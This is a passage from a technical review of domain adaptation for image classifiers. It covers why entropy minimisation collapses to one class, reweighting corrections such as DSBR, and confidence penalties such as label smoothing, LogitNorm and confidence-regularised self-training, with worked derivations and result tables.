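The last step makes the class-confusion loss penalise a network for putting every input in one class, which minimising entropy alone can lead it to do. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives every image in the batch a probability of 0.99 for "car". The row for "car" then contributes 0.01 and the row for "truck" 0.99, so the loss is 0.5. If the network instead gives half the images 0.99 for "car" and the other half 0.99 for "truck", the loss is about 0.02, although the average entropy is 0.056 in both cases. In general, a network that gives every input the same probabilities has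 a class-confusion loss of 1 − 1/K, however confident it is.

The VisDA results are consistent with that difference. The table gives accuracy in percent on the photographs:

| Training | Car | Truck | Plant | Knife | Mean of 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 59.1 | 8.5 | 81.0 | 17.9 | 52.4 |
| With entropy minimisation | 48.3 | 16.0 | 46.5 | 27.3 | 57.0 |
| With the class-confusion loss | 71.5 | 36.9 | 89.4 | 93.2 | 78.8 |

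Entropy minimisation raised mean accuracy but cut accuracy on plants by almost half. The class-confusion loss improved accuracy on all four of these classes, although the network still misclassified nearly two thirds of the trucks.

Overconfidence limits the method. If the network labels a car "truck" with a probability of 0.99, the car adds almost nothing to the loss, so the loss does little to correct the error directly. The temperature is meant to soften such predictions. On Office-31, a smaller set of office objects, adding the temperature to the products alone raised average accuracy from 85.9% to 87.2%, but accuracy fell on one of the six transfer tasks.

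### Inputs from unknown classes

A softmax classifier with six vehicle classes has to assign a horse to one of them, but it doesn't have to assign every horse to the same one. *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) examined which classes such inputs are assigned to. A network was trained on labelled images from six classes and unlabelled images, some of which came from four other classes. It used its own predictions as labels (pseudo-labels) for the unlabelled images.

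The pseudo-labels were balanced on images from the six known classes and very uneven on images from the unknown classes. The imbalance grew during training until the network assigned every image from the unknown classes to a single known class. It then assigned many images from the other five known classes to that class too. The paper suggests that labelled examples keep correcting the network's mistakes on known classes but can't correct them on unknown ones. The experiment involved no change of domain, so a closed list of classes and self-training were enough to produce a severe bias.

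### How aligning domains can backfire

Many adaptation methods train a network to produce features with the same distribution for source and target inputs. Adversarial methods also train a second network, the discriminator, to tell source features from target features, and adjust the first network so that the discriminator does badly. If this works, a classifier trained on source features should also work on target features.

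Feature alignment works only if both domains contain the same classes in similar proportions. If the alignment is perfect, the classifier receives the same mix of features from both domains, so it must return the same mix of predictions for both. If the source has equal numbers of six kinds of vehicle, including trucks, a sixth of the target photographs will get the label "truck", whatever they show. If the target photographs show only cars and buses, the classifier can label at most a third of them correctly, because it must give the other four labels to the remaining two thirds.

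Alignment also makes unknown classes harder to detect. Before alignment, the features of a horse may lie far from those of every vehicle, and a user could reject the photograph because of that distance. But the source has no horses, so matching the source and target features perfectly requires the network to move the horse features in among the vehicle features. The classifier may then label horses as vehicles with the same confidence as real ones.

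Negative transfer occurs when adaptation leaves a network less accurate than training on the source alone. Jin and colleagues report results for Office-Home when the target contains only 25 of the 65 source classes. DAN, a standard method that matches the feature distributions of the two domains, raised average accuracy from 53.7% to 56.3% but did worse than source-only training on five of the 12 transfer tasks. The class-confusion loss, which doesn't align the domains, reached 75.1%.

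Later methods try to align only the classes that the domains share. They give each example a weight between 0 and 1, ideally 1 for a shared class and 0 for a class that exists in only one domain. In *Tackling Dimensional Collapse toward Comprehensive Universal Domain Adaptation*, Fang, Lu and Lin (2025) found that these methods did worse than source-only training when most source classes were missing from the target.

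To find out why, Fang and colleagues first assumed perfect knowledge of which examples belonged to shared classes, then introduced errors deliberately:

| Classes found only in the source | Highest error rate at which alignment still helps | Actual error rate of common weighting methods |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of all classes | about 35% | about 30% |
| 75% of all classes | about 20% | above 50% |

The weights are computed from the network's features or output probabilities, so they can be no better than the features. Fang and colleagues found that target features deteriorated as source-only classes became more common. When these made up 60% of all classes, the features of target images no longer varied in some directions, and at 75% this loss of variation was worse. Adding labels for 10% of the target images to the training largely prevented this. They argue that training with the source loss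 makes the network learn whatever separates the source classes, so if most of those classes don't occur in the target, it learns little that describes the target images.

Their remedy therefore adds information about the target instead of removing source examples. It also trains the network to give similar features to altered copies of the same unlabelled image. They tested this self-supervised training on Office-Home with 50 source-only, 10 shared and 5 target-only classes. The score was the harmonic mean of accuracy on shared and on target-only classes, which is low if either is low. Adding the training to one adversarial method raised this score from 25.8% to 59.3%, and from 41.5% to 89.5% in a similar test on VisDA.

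### How sharpening predictions leads to collapse

Entropy minimisation adapts a trained network to unlabelled target data by making its predictions more confident. A common version, Tent, changes only the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalisation layers as the data arrive. Entropy minimisation often raises accuracy, but sometimes the network collapses and predicts the same class for every input. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trace this collapse to a class-level bias that exists before adaptation begins.

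In this account, training on the source arranges the features of each class in a compact cluster, and the classifier draws a boundary between the clusters. On target data the features shift but the boundary does not move. Some clusters drift towards others and partly cross the boundary, so the network predicts some classes too often and others too rarely. Entropy minimisation then tightens the groups on each side of the boundary, including the inputs that have crossed to the wrong side.

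Nielen and colleagues measured predicted class frequencies before and after adaptation. For the medical examples, they trained a network to tell tumours from normal tissue in images from one hospital, then adapted it to images from other hospitals. For natural images, they used ImageNet-C.

| Target data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
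| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At Hospital 5, the network must have missed at least 70% of the tumours to reach 85%, even if it called all the normal images normal. After adaptation, it missed all of them. The researchers suggest that the geyser result is plausibly due to fog, which makes many pictures look like geysers.

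A simplified calculation shows how a majority can take over. With two classes, let z be the difference between the logits and p the probability of the first class. The derivative of the entropy with respect to z is

−z × p × (1 − p)

Lowering the entropy therefore moves z away from zero, towards whichever class is already ahead. The push is strongest at a confidence of about 0.82 and weakens as confidence approaches 0.5 or 1. For example, suppose 85 of 100 images have a logit difference of 1.5 in favour of "normal" and the other 15 have the same difference in favour of "tumour". If adaptation can only add one common number to all the logit differences, the 85 images outweigh the 15 and the number moves in favour of "normal". The 15 get closer to the boundary and eventually cross it, after which they also push the number towards "normal".

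Real adaptation can do more than this because it changes the features at many layers. At Hospital 4 it reduced the excess of "normal" from 13 points to less than 3, so entropy minimisation doesn't always amplify a bias. Nielen and colleagues conclude that a network collapses when the initial bias is strong enough. Their four examples fit this conclusion but don't show where the threshold is.

They also tested an earlier explanation, that a few inputs with unusually large gradients cause the collapse. They ranked the inputs by gradient size and ran the adaptation separately on different parts of the ranking. Performance was essentially the same for every part, both where adaptation normally succeeds and where it fails.

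### Correcting the bias during adaptation

If the dominant class wins because it has more inputs, giving those inputs less weight should help. The correction proposed by Nielen and colleagues, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), multiplies the entropy of each input by

1 / (K × share of the class the network predicts for it)

With two classes and predicted shares of 85% and 15%, the weights are 0.59 and 3.33. In the example with 100 images, the two classes then have equal total weight, since 85 × 0.59 and 15 × 3.33 are both about 50. The method starts with equal shares and updates them after each batch, usually to 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the share in the new batch.

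The table compares the two methods on a ResNet, with all figures in percent. The medical rows give balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies of the individual classes.

| Target data | No adaptation | Entropy minimisation | DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, five hospitals | 87.4 | 87.9 | 96.5 |
| Tumour tissue, four organs | 86.6 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| Mammograms | 59.4 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
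| Brain MRI | 42.9 | 44.3 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 31.4 | 32.2 | 49.7 |

Entropy minimisation's average change in the first row is close to zero because it combines successes with collapses. On a substantial fraction of the 20 pairs of hospitals, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. DSBR did not collapse on any pair. Across the four medical datasets, it gained an average of 4.2 points with the ResNet and 2.6 with a Vision Transformer. It helped least with brain scans, where the ResNet gained 1.1 points and the Vision Transformer lost 0.7. The researchers attribute this to weak source models trained on few scans. The brain scans were also the most unbalanced dataset, which might hurt a method that weights all predicted classes equally. But DSBR held up well when the researchers made ImageNet-C heavily unbalanced, so imbalance alone may not explain the weaker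 results.

DSBR also recovered classes that had almost disappeared from the network's predictions. On ImageNet-C, the predicted share for African elephants was 0.00% before adaptation, although they made up 0.09% of the images. Adaptation raised it to 0.04% with DSBR and 0.01% with plain entropy minimisation. DSBR came closer to the true share than entropy minimisation did in eight of ten such classes.

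These results are good evidence that the bias drives the collapse, because DSBR changes only the weights in the entropy loss and the collapses disappear. The evidence that merging clusters cause the bias is weaker, because it consists mainly of two-dimensional maps of the features, which can distort distances. The paper also reports the probability that the network gives a random tumour image a higher tumour score than a random normal one. This probability doesn't depend on where the boundary lies, and for the unadapted ResNet it averaged 97.0% over the hospital pairs. The two classes therefore can't have merged completely in most pairs, and some of the bias probably comes from a boundary that is in the wrong place for the new hospital.

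Class-level bias and overconfidence also responded differently. On the breast tissue images, DSBR reduced the ResNet's ECE from 8.4% to 2.9%, while plain entropy minimisation raised it to 9.9%. On the mammograms, DSBR improved accuracy but raised ECE from 38.4% to 41.7%.

### Bias in other forms of adaptation

Similar biases appear when the target keeps changing. *Mitigating the Bias in the Model for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Chung, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined EATA, an adaptation method that also minimises entropy but filters out unreliable inputs. On ImageNet-C, EATA reached 49.81% accuracy but predicted some classes far more often than others, and 25% of its predictions had a confidence above 0.95. This doesn't prove overconfidence, since a network that is right half the time could be right on its most confident quarter. Adding two losses, one that draws features towards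 the average of their predicted class and one that keeps them near the source averages, made the predicted classes more even, lowered the confidence and raised accuracy to 51.32%. The experiment changed too much at once to show whether the bias caused the high confidence or the reverse.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) found in *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* that adaptation during use improved accuracy on VisDA when batches were large and the classes balanced. With small or unbalanced batches, performance dropped badly, and one method predicted only one or a few classes. Regularised self-training can also weaken this feedback by penalising confident pseudo-labels.

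### Rival explanations for the bias

None of this shows that cross-entropy causes the bias. The simplest alternative explanation is class imbalance in the training data. A network trained on many more cars than trucks will tend to predict "car" when uncertain, and self-training can make this worse. *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) reports that pseudo-labels can be even more imbalanced than the true classes.

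Label shift is another possible cause. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of cars and trucks gives an image a probability of 0.6 for "truck" and 0.4 for "car". If the target has nine cars for every truck, the right answer is probably "car". *RLSbench* (2023) corrects for this by multiplying each probability by the estimated target share of the class divided by its source share. Here the factors are 0.2 for "truck" and 1.8 for "car", and after the results are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of "car" is 0.86. An uncorrected network would predict too many trucks even if its probabilities were perfect for the source.

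Neither of these explains the bias in the breast tissue images. Each hospital's images are half tumour and half normal, yet the network classified 85% of one hospital's images as normal before any adaptation. The closed list of classes can't explain it either, because the target contains no unknown classes.

The remaining possible cause is the features. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) reports a similar bias without any change of domain, in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with FixMatch, a popular self-training method. The training data had four labelled images per class and a balanced set of unlabelled ones. The pseudo-labels were still highly unbalanced throughout training, which the paper attributes to similarities between classes. Chance might also contribute, since with only four labelled examples per class, some classes may get more typical examples than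 others.

However, cross-entropy training may itself produce features that separate the source classes well and the target classes badly, for example by favouring shortcut features. The loss would then cause the bias through the merged clusters, so finding such clusters doesn't settle whether the loss is responsible.

### Whether cross-entropy causes the bias

The direct test would train the same network on the same source data with different losses, then compare how often each version predicts each class on the target data. A limited literature search found no such experiment. Some adaptation methods change the source loss, but for other reasons and as part of a larger procedure. For example, *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) softens the source labels slightly to get tight, evenly separated clusters.

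The closest comparison is *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, in which Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks with cross-entropy, squared error and a third loss for continuous quantities, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs across eight datasets. With all three losses, the outputs tended to move towards a constant close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For cross-entropy, that best answer is the class frequencies in the training data. In the networks they examined closely, unfamiliar inputs produced smaller signals in the later layers, so terms that don't depend on the input increasingly determined the output.

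This drift could produce a strong class-level bias without any overconfidence. Suppose a ten-class network gives all highly unfamiliar inputs a probability of 0.11 for "truck" and slightly less than 0.10 for each other class. It would label all these inputs "truck", with a confidence of only 0.11. But the drift doesn't explain biased predictions made with high confidence, such as those of the satellite classifiers that stayed confident under heavy cloud.

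The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the networks had different tasks. The networks trained with cross-entropy predicted classes, while those trained with squared error predicted the reward for each possible choice: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. A network whose predictions approach these values will decline, whereas one with only class outputs has to name a class, and this difference comes from the option to decline rather than from squared error.

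The bias may not require cross-entropy. Fang and colleagues used squared error as the source loss in a small artificial example showing the effect of source-only classes. The network still learned a mixture of the direction that mattered in the target and one that mattered only for source classes. The example doesn't measure class frequencies, but it suggests that any loss that rewards separating the source classes could have a similar effect.

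In *CoCoA-Mix*, Hong, Lee and Myung (2025) adapt models that process both images and text. They argue that cross-entropy handles confusable classes badly because its gradients depend on individual probabilities and not on the relations between classes. They add a second term, w × (1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability of the correct class and w sets the strength. But cross-entropy's gradient on each wrong class equals that class's probability, so it already pushes hardest against the most probable wrong class. The added term multiplies this gradient by 1 + w × p_y for every wrong class, which changes how much each example counts but not how the gradient is divided among the wrong classes.

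Experiments have therefore demonstrated the later part of the causal chain. Networks trained on one domain can be strongly biased towards certain classes on another, even when the classes are balanced in both. If the bias is strong, entropy minimisation can make the predictions collapse, and reweighting the predicted classes prevents this. The claim that cross-entropy training on the source produced the initial bias is inferred from its known effects on confidence and shortcuts. Temperature scaling shows that overconfident outputs alone can't have produced the bias. They could still affect adaptation, though not always for the worse, since entropy minimisation barely changes predictions that are already nearly certain.

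The hospital data would suit the missing experiment because their balanced classes rule out two of the rival explanations. One could retrain the networks of Nielen and colleagues with a loss that limits the margin, match their accuracy on the source hospital to that of the originals, and check whether the retrained networks still classify 85% of Hospital 5's images as normal.

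## Penalties on confidence during training

Several existing losses limit the margin, but they were mostly designed to improve accuracy or calibration and were rarely tested on a different domain. Broadly, a confidence penalty is any change to the training loss that discourages very peaked outputs. Some of these changes give the loss a minimum at finite logits. Others only reduce how much the loss falls as the logits grow, or make the loss independent of their scale.

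### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, which Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2015, keeps cross-entropy but replaces the one-hot labels. With K classes and strength ε, the smoothed label is

1 − ε + ε/K for the correct class, and ε/K for every other class

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, label smoothing assigns a target probability of 0.91 to the correct class and 0.01 to each of the other nine. If q_k is the smoothed label for class k and p_k is the network's probability, the loss is −Σ q_k log p_k, and its gradient with respect to the logit for class k is p_k − q_k. The gradient is zero when the network's probabilities equal the smoothed labels. The correct class's logit then exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91, or about 4.5.

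If the correct logit lies g above nine equal wrong logits, the loss is

log(1 + 9 exp(−g)) + 0.09g

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which always falls as g grows. The second term makes a larger gap costly.

| Logit gap | Confidence | Cross-entropy | Loss with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.797 | 0.977 |
| 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.095 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.900 |

The best gap grows with the number of classes. At a strength of 0.1, it is 2.9 for two classes and 9.1 for a thousand, although the best confidence stays between 0.90 and 0.95.

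The smoothed label is not a calibrated target. If 70% of images with a certain appearance are cars, a ten-class network that minimised the smoothed loss perfectly would give "car" a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.01 = 0.64. Smoothing improves calibration only if this underconfidence roughly cancels the overconfidence that comes from fitting a finite sample. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, varied the strength for a 50-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

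| Strength ε | ECE (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.73 | 65.02 |
| 0.05 | 3.17 | 65.78 |
| 0.1 | 6.53 | 65.02 |
| 0.2 | 12.05 | 65.39 |
| 0.3 | 18.04 | 65.60 |

A strength of 0.05 helped slightly, while 0.1, a common choice, nearly doubled the calibration error. The best strength also varies between datasets. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) tried strengths from 0.01 to 0.09. ECE was lowest at 0.01 on house numbers, where accuracy was 95%, and at 0.09 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was about 64%. The best strength fell when they trained a network on more CIFAR-10 images.

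### The entropy penalty

The method known specifically as the confidence penalty acts on the network's output instead of the label. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract a multiple of the output's entropy H from the loss:

loss = −log p_y − βH

The derivative of H with respect to the logit z_i is p_i(−log p_i − H). Writing p for the probability of the correct class, the gradient of the whole loss is therefore

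p − 1 + βp(log p + H) for the correct class, and p_i + βp_i(log p_i + H) for every other class

At the minimum both expressions are zero. The second gives log p_i = −H − 1/β, so all the wrong classes have the same probability. The first gives log p = −H + (1 − p)/(βp). The logit gap is the difference between these two logarithms:

gap = (1 − p)/(βp) + 1/β = 1/(βp)

With ten classes, p must also equal 1/(1 + 9 exp(−gap)). Solving the two equations together gives the best output for a training example with one fixed label:

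| β | Probability of the correct class | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 2.1 |

A β of 0.25 has nearly the same optimum as label smoothing with a strength of 0.1, while a β of 0.1 hardly limits the final confidence.

Pereyra and colleagues chose β by its effect on performance. The best value was 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that also has ten classes. The MNIST network classified about 98.8% of the test digits correctly, so if its outputs were near the optimum of 0.48, it was severely underconfident. The paper doesn't report calibration, but the example shows that the value of β that gives the best accuracy can also give poorly calibrated probabilities.

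They compared the penalty with label smoothing on several tasks, with these test results:

| Task and measure | Baseline | Label smoothing | Entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, error (%) | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, error (%) | 7.04 | 6.89 | 6.77 |
| Penn Treebank text, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| English–German translation, BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 |
| TIMIT speech, phoneme error (%) | 23.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 |

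Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word, so lower is better. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and higher is better. The gains on images were small, and the entropy penalty gave no improvement on CIFAR-10 once training included altered copies of the images. The lower perplexity matters more for calibration because it means better probabilities on new text. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) argues that the search over penalty strengths for translation was too coarse for a fair comparison.

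Label smoothing and the entropy penalty both pull the output p towards the uniform distribution u. Label smoothing amounts to adding a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(u‖p) = Σ u_k log(u_k/p_k), and the entropy penalty adds a multiple of KL(p‖u). (Pereyra and colleagues print a minus sign before the smoothing term, although their text says that it is added.) KL(u‖p) grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, whereas KL(p‖u) is at most log K.

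Label smoothing lowers the confidence of an already very confident network more strongly than the entropy penalty does. With ten classes and a gap of 10 between the correct logit and each of the others, the gradient pulling the correct logit down is about 0.09 under label smoothing with a strength of 0.1. It is about 0.002 under the entropy penalty with β = 0.5, even though that penalty has a smaller optimal gap.

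### Focal loss and a penalty with a threshold

Focal loss, originally a method for object detection, multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the correct class becomes more probable:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 3, an example at p = 0.9 counts a thousandth as much as it would under cross-entropy. The loss still keeps falling until p = 1, so focal loss weakens the reward for confidence without setting a finite target. When similar inputs have different labels, its minimum lies below the true probability. If 90% of images that look a certain way are cars and 10% are buses, a two-class network minimises focal loss with γ = 3 by giving "car" a probability of only 0.65.

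Liu and colleagues argue that label smoothing, the entropy penalty and focal loss share a weakness, because all of them approximate a penalty that pushes every logit gap towards zero, including gaps that are already small. Their alternative penalises only the part of a gap that exceeds a threshold m:

loss = −log p_y + λ Σ_k max(0, z_max − z_k − m)

When the logit gap is below the threshold m, the network trains with ordinary cross-entropy. With ten classes, m = 6 and λ = 0.1, the loss for a correctly classified example is lowest at a gap of exactly 6, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.978. On CIFAR-10, with a 50-layer network, this loss reduced ECE from 5.85% to 1.16%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reduced ECE from 3.73% to 1.64%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 65.0% to 64.7%.

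### Fixing the length of the logit vector

LogitNorm, which Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, divides the logits by the length of the logit vector before the softmax. With ‖z‖ = √(z_1² + … + z_K²) and a small constant τ, the loss is

loss = −log softmax_y(z / (τ‖z‖))

Multiplying all the logits by c also multiplies ‖z‖ by c, so the loss doesn't change. Once the network classifies an example correctly, it can lower its loss further only by changing the direction of the logit vector.

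Normalising the logits doesn't by itself keep confidence low during training. In a ten-class logit vector of length 1, the correct logit can exceed all the others by at most √(10/9), or 1.054. With τ = 1, the probability of the correct class can't rise above 0.24 and the loss can't fall below 1.42, which makes training difficult. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 on CIFAR-10. Dividing by this τ gives the normalised vector a length of 25, so the gap between the correct logit and the others can reach 26, and the probability can come within a ten-billionth of 1.

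The low confidence appears when the network is in use and the softmax receives unnormalised logits. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with LogitNorm, the average length of the logit vector was 1.48 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes. After ordinary training, the lengths were 12.80 and 10.91, both large enough for near certainty. The LogitNorm loss does not directly shorten the vectors of unfamiliar inputs. They may be shorter because such inputs tend to produce smaller signals in a network's later layers, as Kang and colleagues observed.

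Wei and colleagues tested whether a threshold on confidence could separate ordinary images from outliers. They measured this with FPR95, the share of outliers that the threshold wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary images. LogitNorm reduced the average FPR95 across six outlier datasets from 49.5% to 15.7% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 79.8% to 58.5% for the CIFAR-100 network. Accuracy on the ordinary images hardly changed. The benefit varied between outlier datasets, and for the CIFAR-100 network it was only about one percentage point on Places365, a set of photographs of scenes.

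Making logits small is not enough to get this benefit, because rejecting outliers depends on the difference in confidence between them and the CIFAR-10 images. Wei and colleagues also tried adding a multiple of ‖z‖ to ordinary cross-entropy. The average length of the logit vector fell to 1.90 on CIFAR-10 and 1.74 on house numbers, but average FPR95 was 57.6%, worse than with no penalty.

LogitNorm's probabilities are badly calibrated until they are rescaled. On CIFAR-10, it raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.2% to 67.0%, with an accuracy of 94.7%. The network was extremely underconfident because a ten-class logit vector of length 1.48 can't give any class a probability above 0.35. After temperature scaling, ECE was 0.41% with LogitNorm and 0.66% with ordinary cross-entropy.

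### How a finite target changes the weights

Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent on plain cross-entropy leads a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin solution. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, work out what happens instead when the loss penalises the logits. For two classes, let z be the logit with its sign arranged so that a correct classification is positive. The loss on each example is

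(1 − α) log(1 + exp(−z)) + αf(z)

where f is a convex function that treats positive and negative logits alike. Two-class label smoothing has this form, and so does a penalty on z², as in spectral decoupling. In both cases the loss is lowest at a finite logit.

Every example now has the same finite target, but a linear classifier can't usually place all of them on it. The best compromise is a direction of the weights that makes the spread of the logits small relative to their average, and a length that brings the average close to the target. Beck and colleagues prove that for normally distributed data, or for a loss that is quadratic around its minimum, the best direction is

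w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the inputs after flipping the sign of those in one class. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical statistical method. It depends on all the data, whereas the maximum-margin direction depends on the examples nearest the boundary.

The strength of the penalty changes the length of the weights much more than their direction. It should therefore affect confidence more than accuracy, as it did in the Tiny-ImageNet experiment, where ECE varied almost sixfold and accuracy by less than a percentage point. Beck and colleagues also study data with a noiseless signal in one direction and random noise in many others. With the penalty, the classifier needs one example per dimension to generalise on such data, instead of two.

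The formula also shows when such a penalty would reduce reliance on a shortcut. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the shortcut agrees with the label on 90% of the training examples. Suppose that the stable feature is the label plus noise with variance s². Fisher's discriminant gives the two features contributions to the logit in the ratio

shortcut : stable feature = 0.8/0.36 : 1/s²

The shortcut's scale cancels out, although a large scale was its main advantage under the maximum margin. The stable feature has the greater influence as long as s² is below 0.45. But if the shortcut never fails in the source domain, its variance within each class is zero, and a classifier that minimises the spread of its logits will rely on it over a stable feature that has any noise.

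### Lowering confidence on the source and raising it on the target

In *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, the adaptation method SHOT combines a confidence penalty on the source with entropy minimisation on the target:

1. Train a network on the labelled source with label smoothing of strength 0.1.
2. Set the source data aside and freeze the final classification layer. Continue training the other layers on unlabelled target images, lowering the entropy of each prediction while raising the entropy of the average prediction.
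3. Compute an average feature vector for each class from the network's own predictions, and use the nearest average as each target image's pseudo-label. Add the cross-entropy on these labels to the loss, and update the labels after every pass over the data.

Raising the entropy of the average prediction prevents the network from assigning every image to one class. The accuracies, in percent, show how much this matters:

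| Training | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 79.3 | 60.2 | 46.6 |
| Entropy minimisation only | 83.5 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| With varied predictions | 87.3 | 70.5 | 80.4 |
| With pseudo-labels as well | 88.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 |

These gains come from the whole procedure, of which smoothing is only one part. The paper examines smoothing separately on one Office-Home task, adapting from artworks to clip art. It reports that smoothing and a change to the classification layer may lower the network's accuracy before adaptation, but that the network with all the proposed changes was the most accurate after adaptation.

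It can make sense to lower confidence on the source and then raise it on the target, because only the source has labels. The labels already determine which class each source image should get, so once the network classifies an image correctly, more confidence mostly means larger logits, which smoothing prevents. On the target, making predictions more certain moves the features away from the boundaries between classes, which helps if most images of a class are already on the right side.

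Smoothing may also make entropy minimisation more effective by keeping its gradient larger. At a two-class logit difference of 10, which a network trained with plain cross-entropy can easily reach, the entropy's gradient is only about 0.0005. At 2.9, the optimum for two-class smoothing with a strength of 0.1, it is about 0.14, roughly 300 times larger. A network that is almost certain about every target image would therefore hardly adapt. The SHOT experiments don't test this explanation, since they don't measure gradients or confidence.

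The second stage is also risky because entropy minimisation can make the network more confident in its errors. If the network gives an image a probability of 0.4 for a wrong class and 0.3 for the right one, entropy minimisation can push the wrong class towards 1. SHOT's pseudo-labels are meant to correct such cases, but its evaluation covers only accuracy, not calibration, so the adapted network's probabilities would still need checking.

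### Self-training with softened labels

A penalty can also act during adaptation, when the network learns from its own mistakes. Zou, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Regularized Self-Training*, start with a network trained on the source and repeat two steps:

1. For each class k, find the threshold λ_k that the most confident 20% of the target images predicted as that class exceed. Give each image the class with the largest p_k/λ_k, and leave the image out if no ratio exceeds 1.
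2. Retrain the network on the labelled source images and the selected target images. Then increase the share by five percentage points and choose new pseudo-labels.

Separate thresholds for each class counteract class-level bias. Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.55 for "car" and 0.42 for "truck", but is usually more confident about cars, so the threshold λ is 0.9 for "car" and 0.4 for "truck". Dividing each probability by its class's threshold gives 0.61 for "car" and 1.05 for "truck", so the image is labeled "truck".

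Zou and colleagues tried penalising confidence in either the network's output or the pseudo-labels. Their most successful penalty adds α × KL(u‖p) to the loss on the target images, which has the same effect as smoothing the pseudo-labels. With VisDA's 12 classes and the chosen α of 0.1, the loss on a target image is lowest when the network gives the pseudo-labelled class a probability of 0.917. The loss on the source images is unchanged, so the method penalises confidence only on the target images, where SHOT increases it.

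The alternative replaces each hard pseudo-label with probabilities proportional to (p_k/λ_k)^(1/α). With equal thresholds and α = 0.25, a prediction of 0.6 and 0.4 becomes a label of 0.84 and 0.16, which is sharper than the prediction but softer than a hard label of 1 and 0. Both methods still make the network more certain about the target, but they limit by how much.

| Adaptation task | Source only | Self-training | With KL penalty |
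|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA, accuracy (%) | 51.6 | 76.4 | 77.9 |
| GTA5 to Cityscapes, overlap (%) | 33.8 | 45.9 | 47.1 |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes, overlap (%) | 34.9 | 42.6 | 43.8 |

The last two tasks use computer-generated street scenes as the source and photographs of real streets as the target. The network labels every pixel, and the score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. Self-training produced most of the improvement in all three tasks, and the KL penalty added 1.2 to 1.5 points. On VisDA, combining the KL penalty with softened pseudo-labels raised accuracy to 78.1%, while an entropy penalty gave 76.2%, no better than self-training alone. Zou and colleagues attribute this difference to the KL penalty's steeper gradient at very high confidence.

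They also measured confidence after the first round on the GTA5 task. The penalty lowered average confidence from 85.5% to 84.5% on correctly labelled pixels and from 71.6% to 66.3% on wrongly labelled ones. This is more direct evidence that the penalty curbed confident mistakes than the accuracy gain is, but the two averages were still only 18 points apart, so many errors still had high confidence.

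### Lost information about similar classes

A network's probabilities for the wrong classes contain useful information. According to Pereyra and colleagues, a network that assigns "Audi" a higher probability than "carrot" for a picture of a BMW is better than one that does the reverse. Uniform label smoothing gives both wrong classes the same target probability. *Preserving Fine-Grain Feature Information in Classification via Entropic Regularization* (2022) notes that uniformly smoothed labels carry no information about finer distinctions between classes.

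Ordinary labels also contain no information about how the wrong classes differ, since they assign each one zero. But training with plain cross-entropy never reaches these targets, so the wrong classes' probabilities can stay different from one another as they all shrink. Label smoothing has a finite optimum where these probabilities are equal, and any difference between them adds to the loss. The same is true of the entropy penalty, whose optimum also gives the wrong classes equal probabilities.

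One answer is to use soft labels that aren't uniform. In distillation, a network learns from another trained network's probabilities, which can be higher for "Audi" than for "carrot". The softened pseudo-labels of Zou and colleagues similarly keep the order of the classes when the thresholds are equal. Both methods depend on the probabilities they start from, so if those probabilities misrepresent which classes are similar, the network trained on them can learn the same error.

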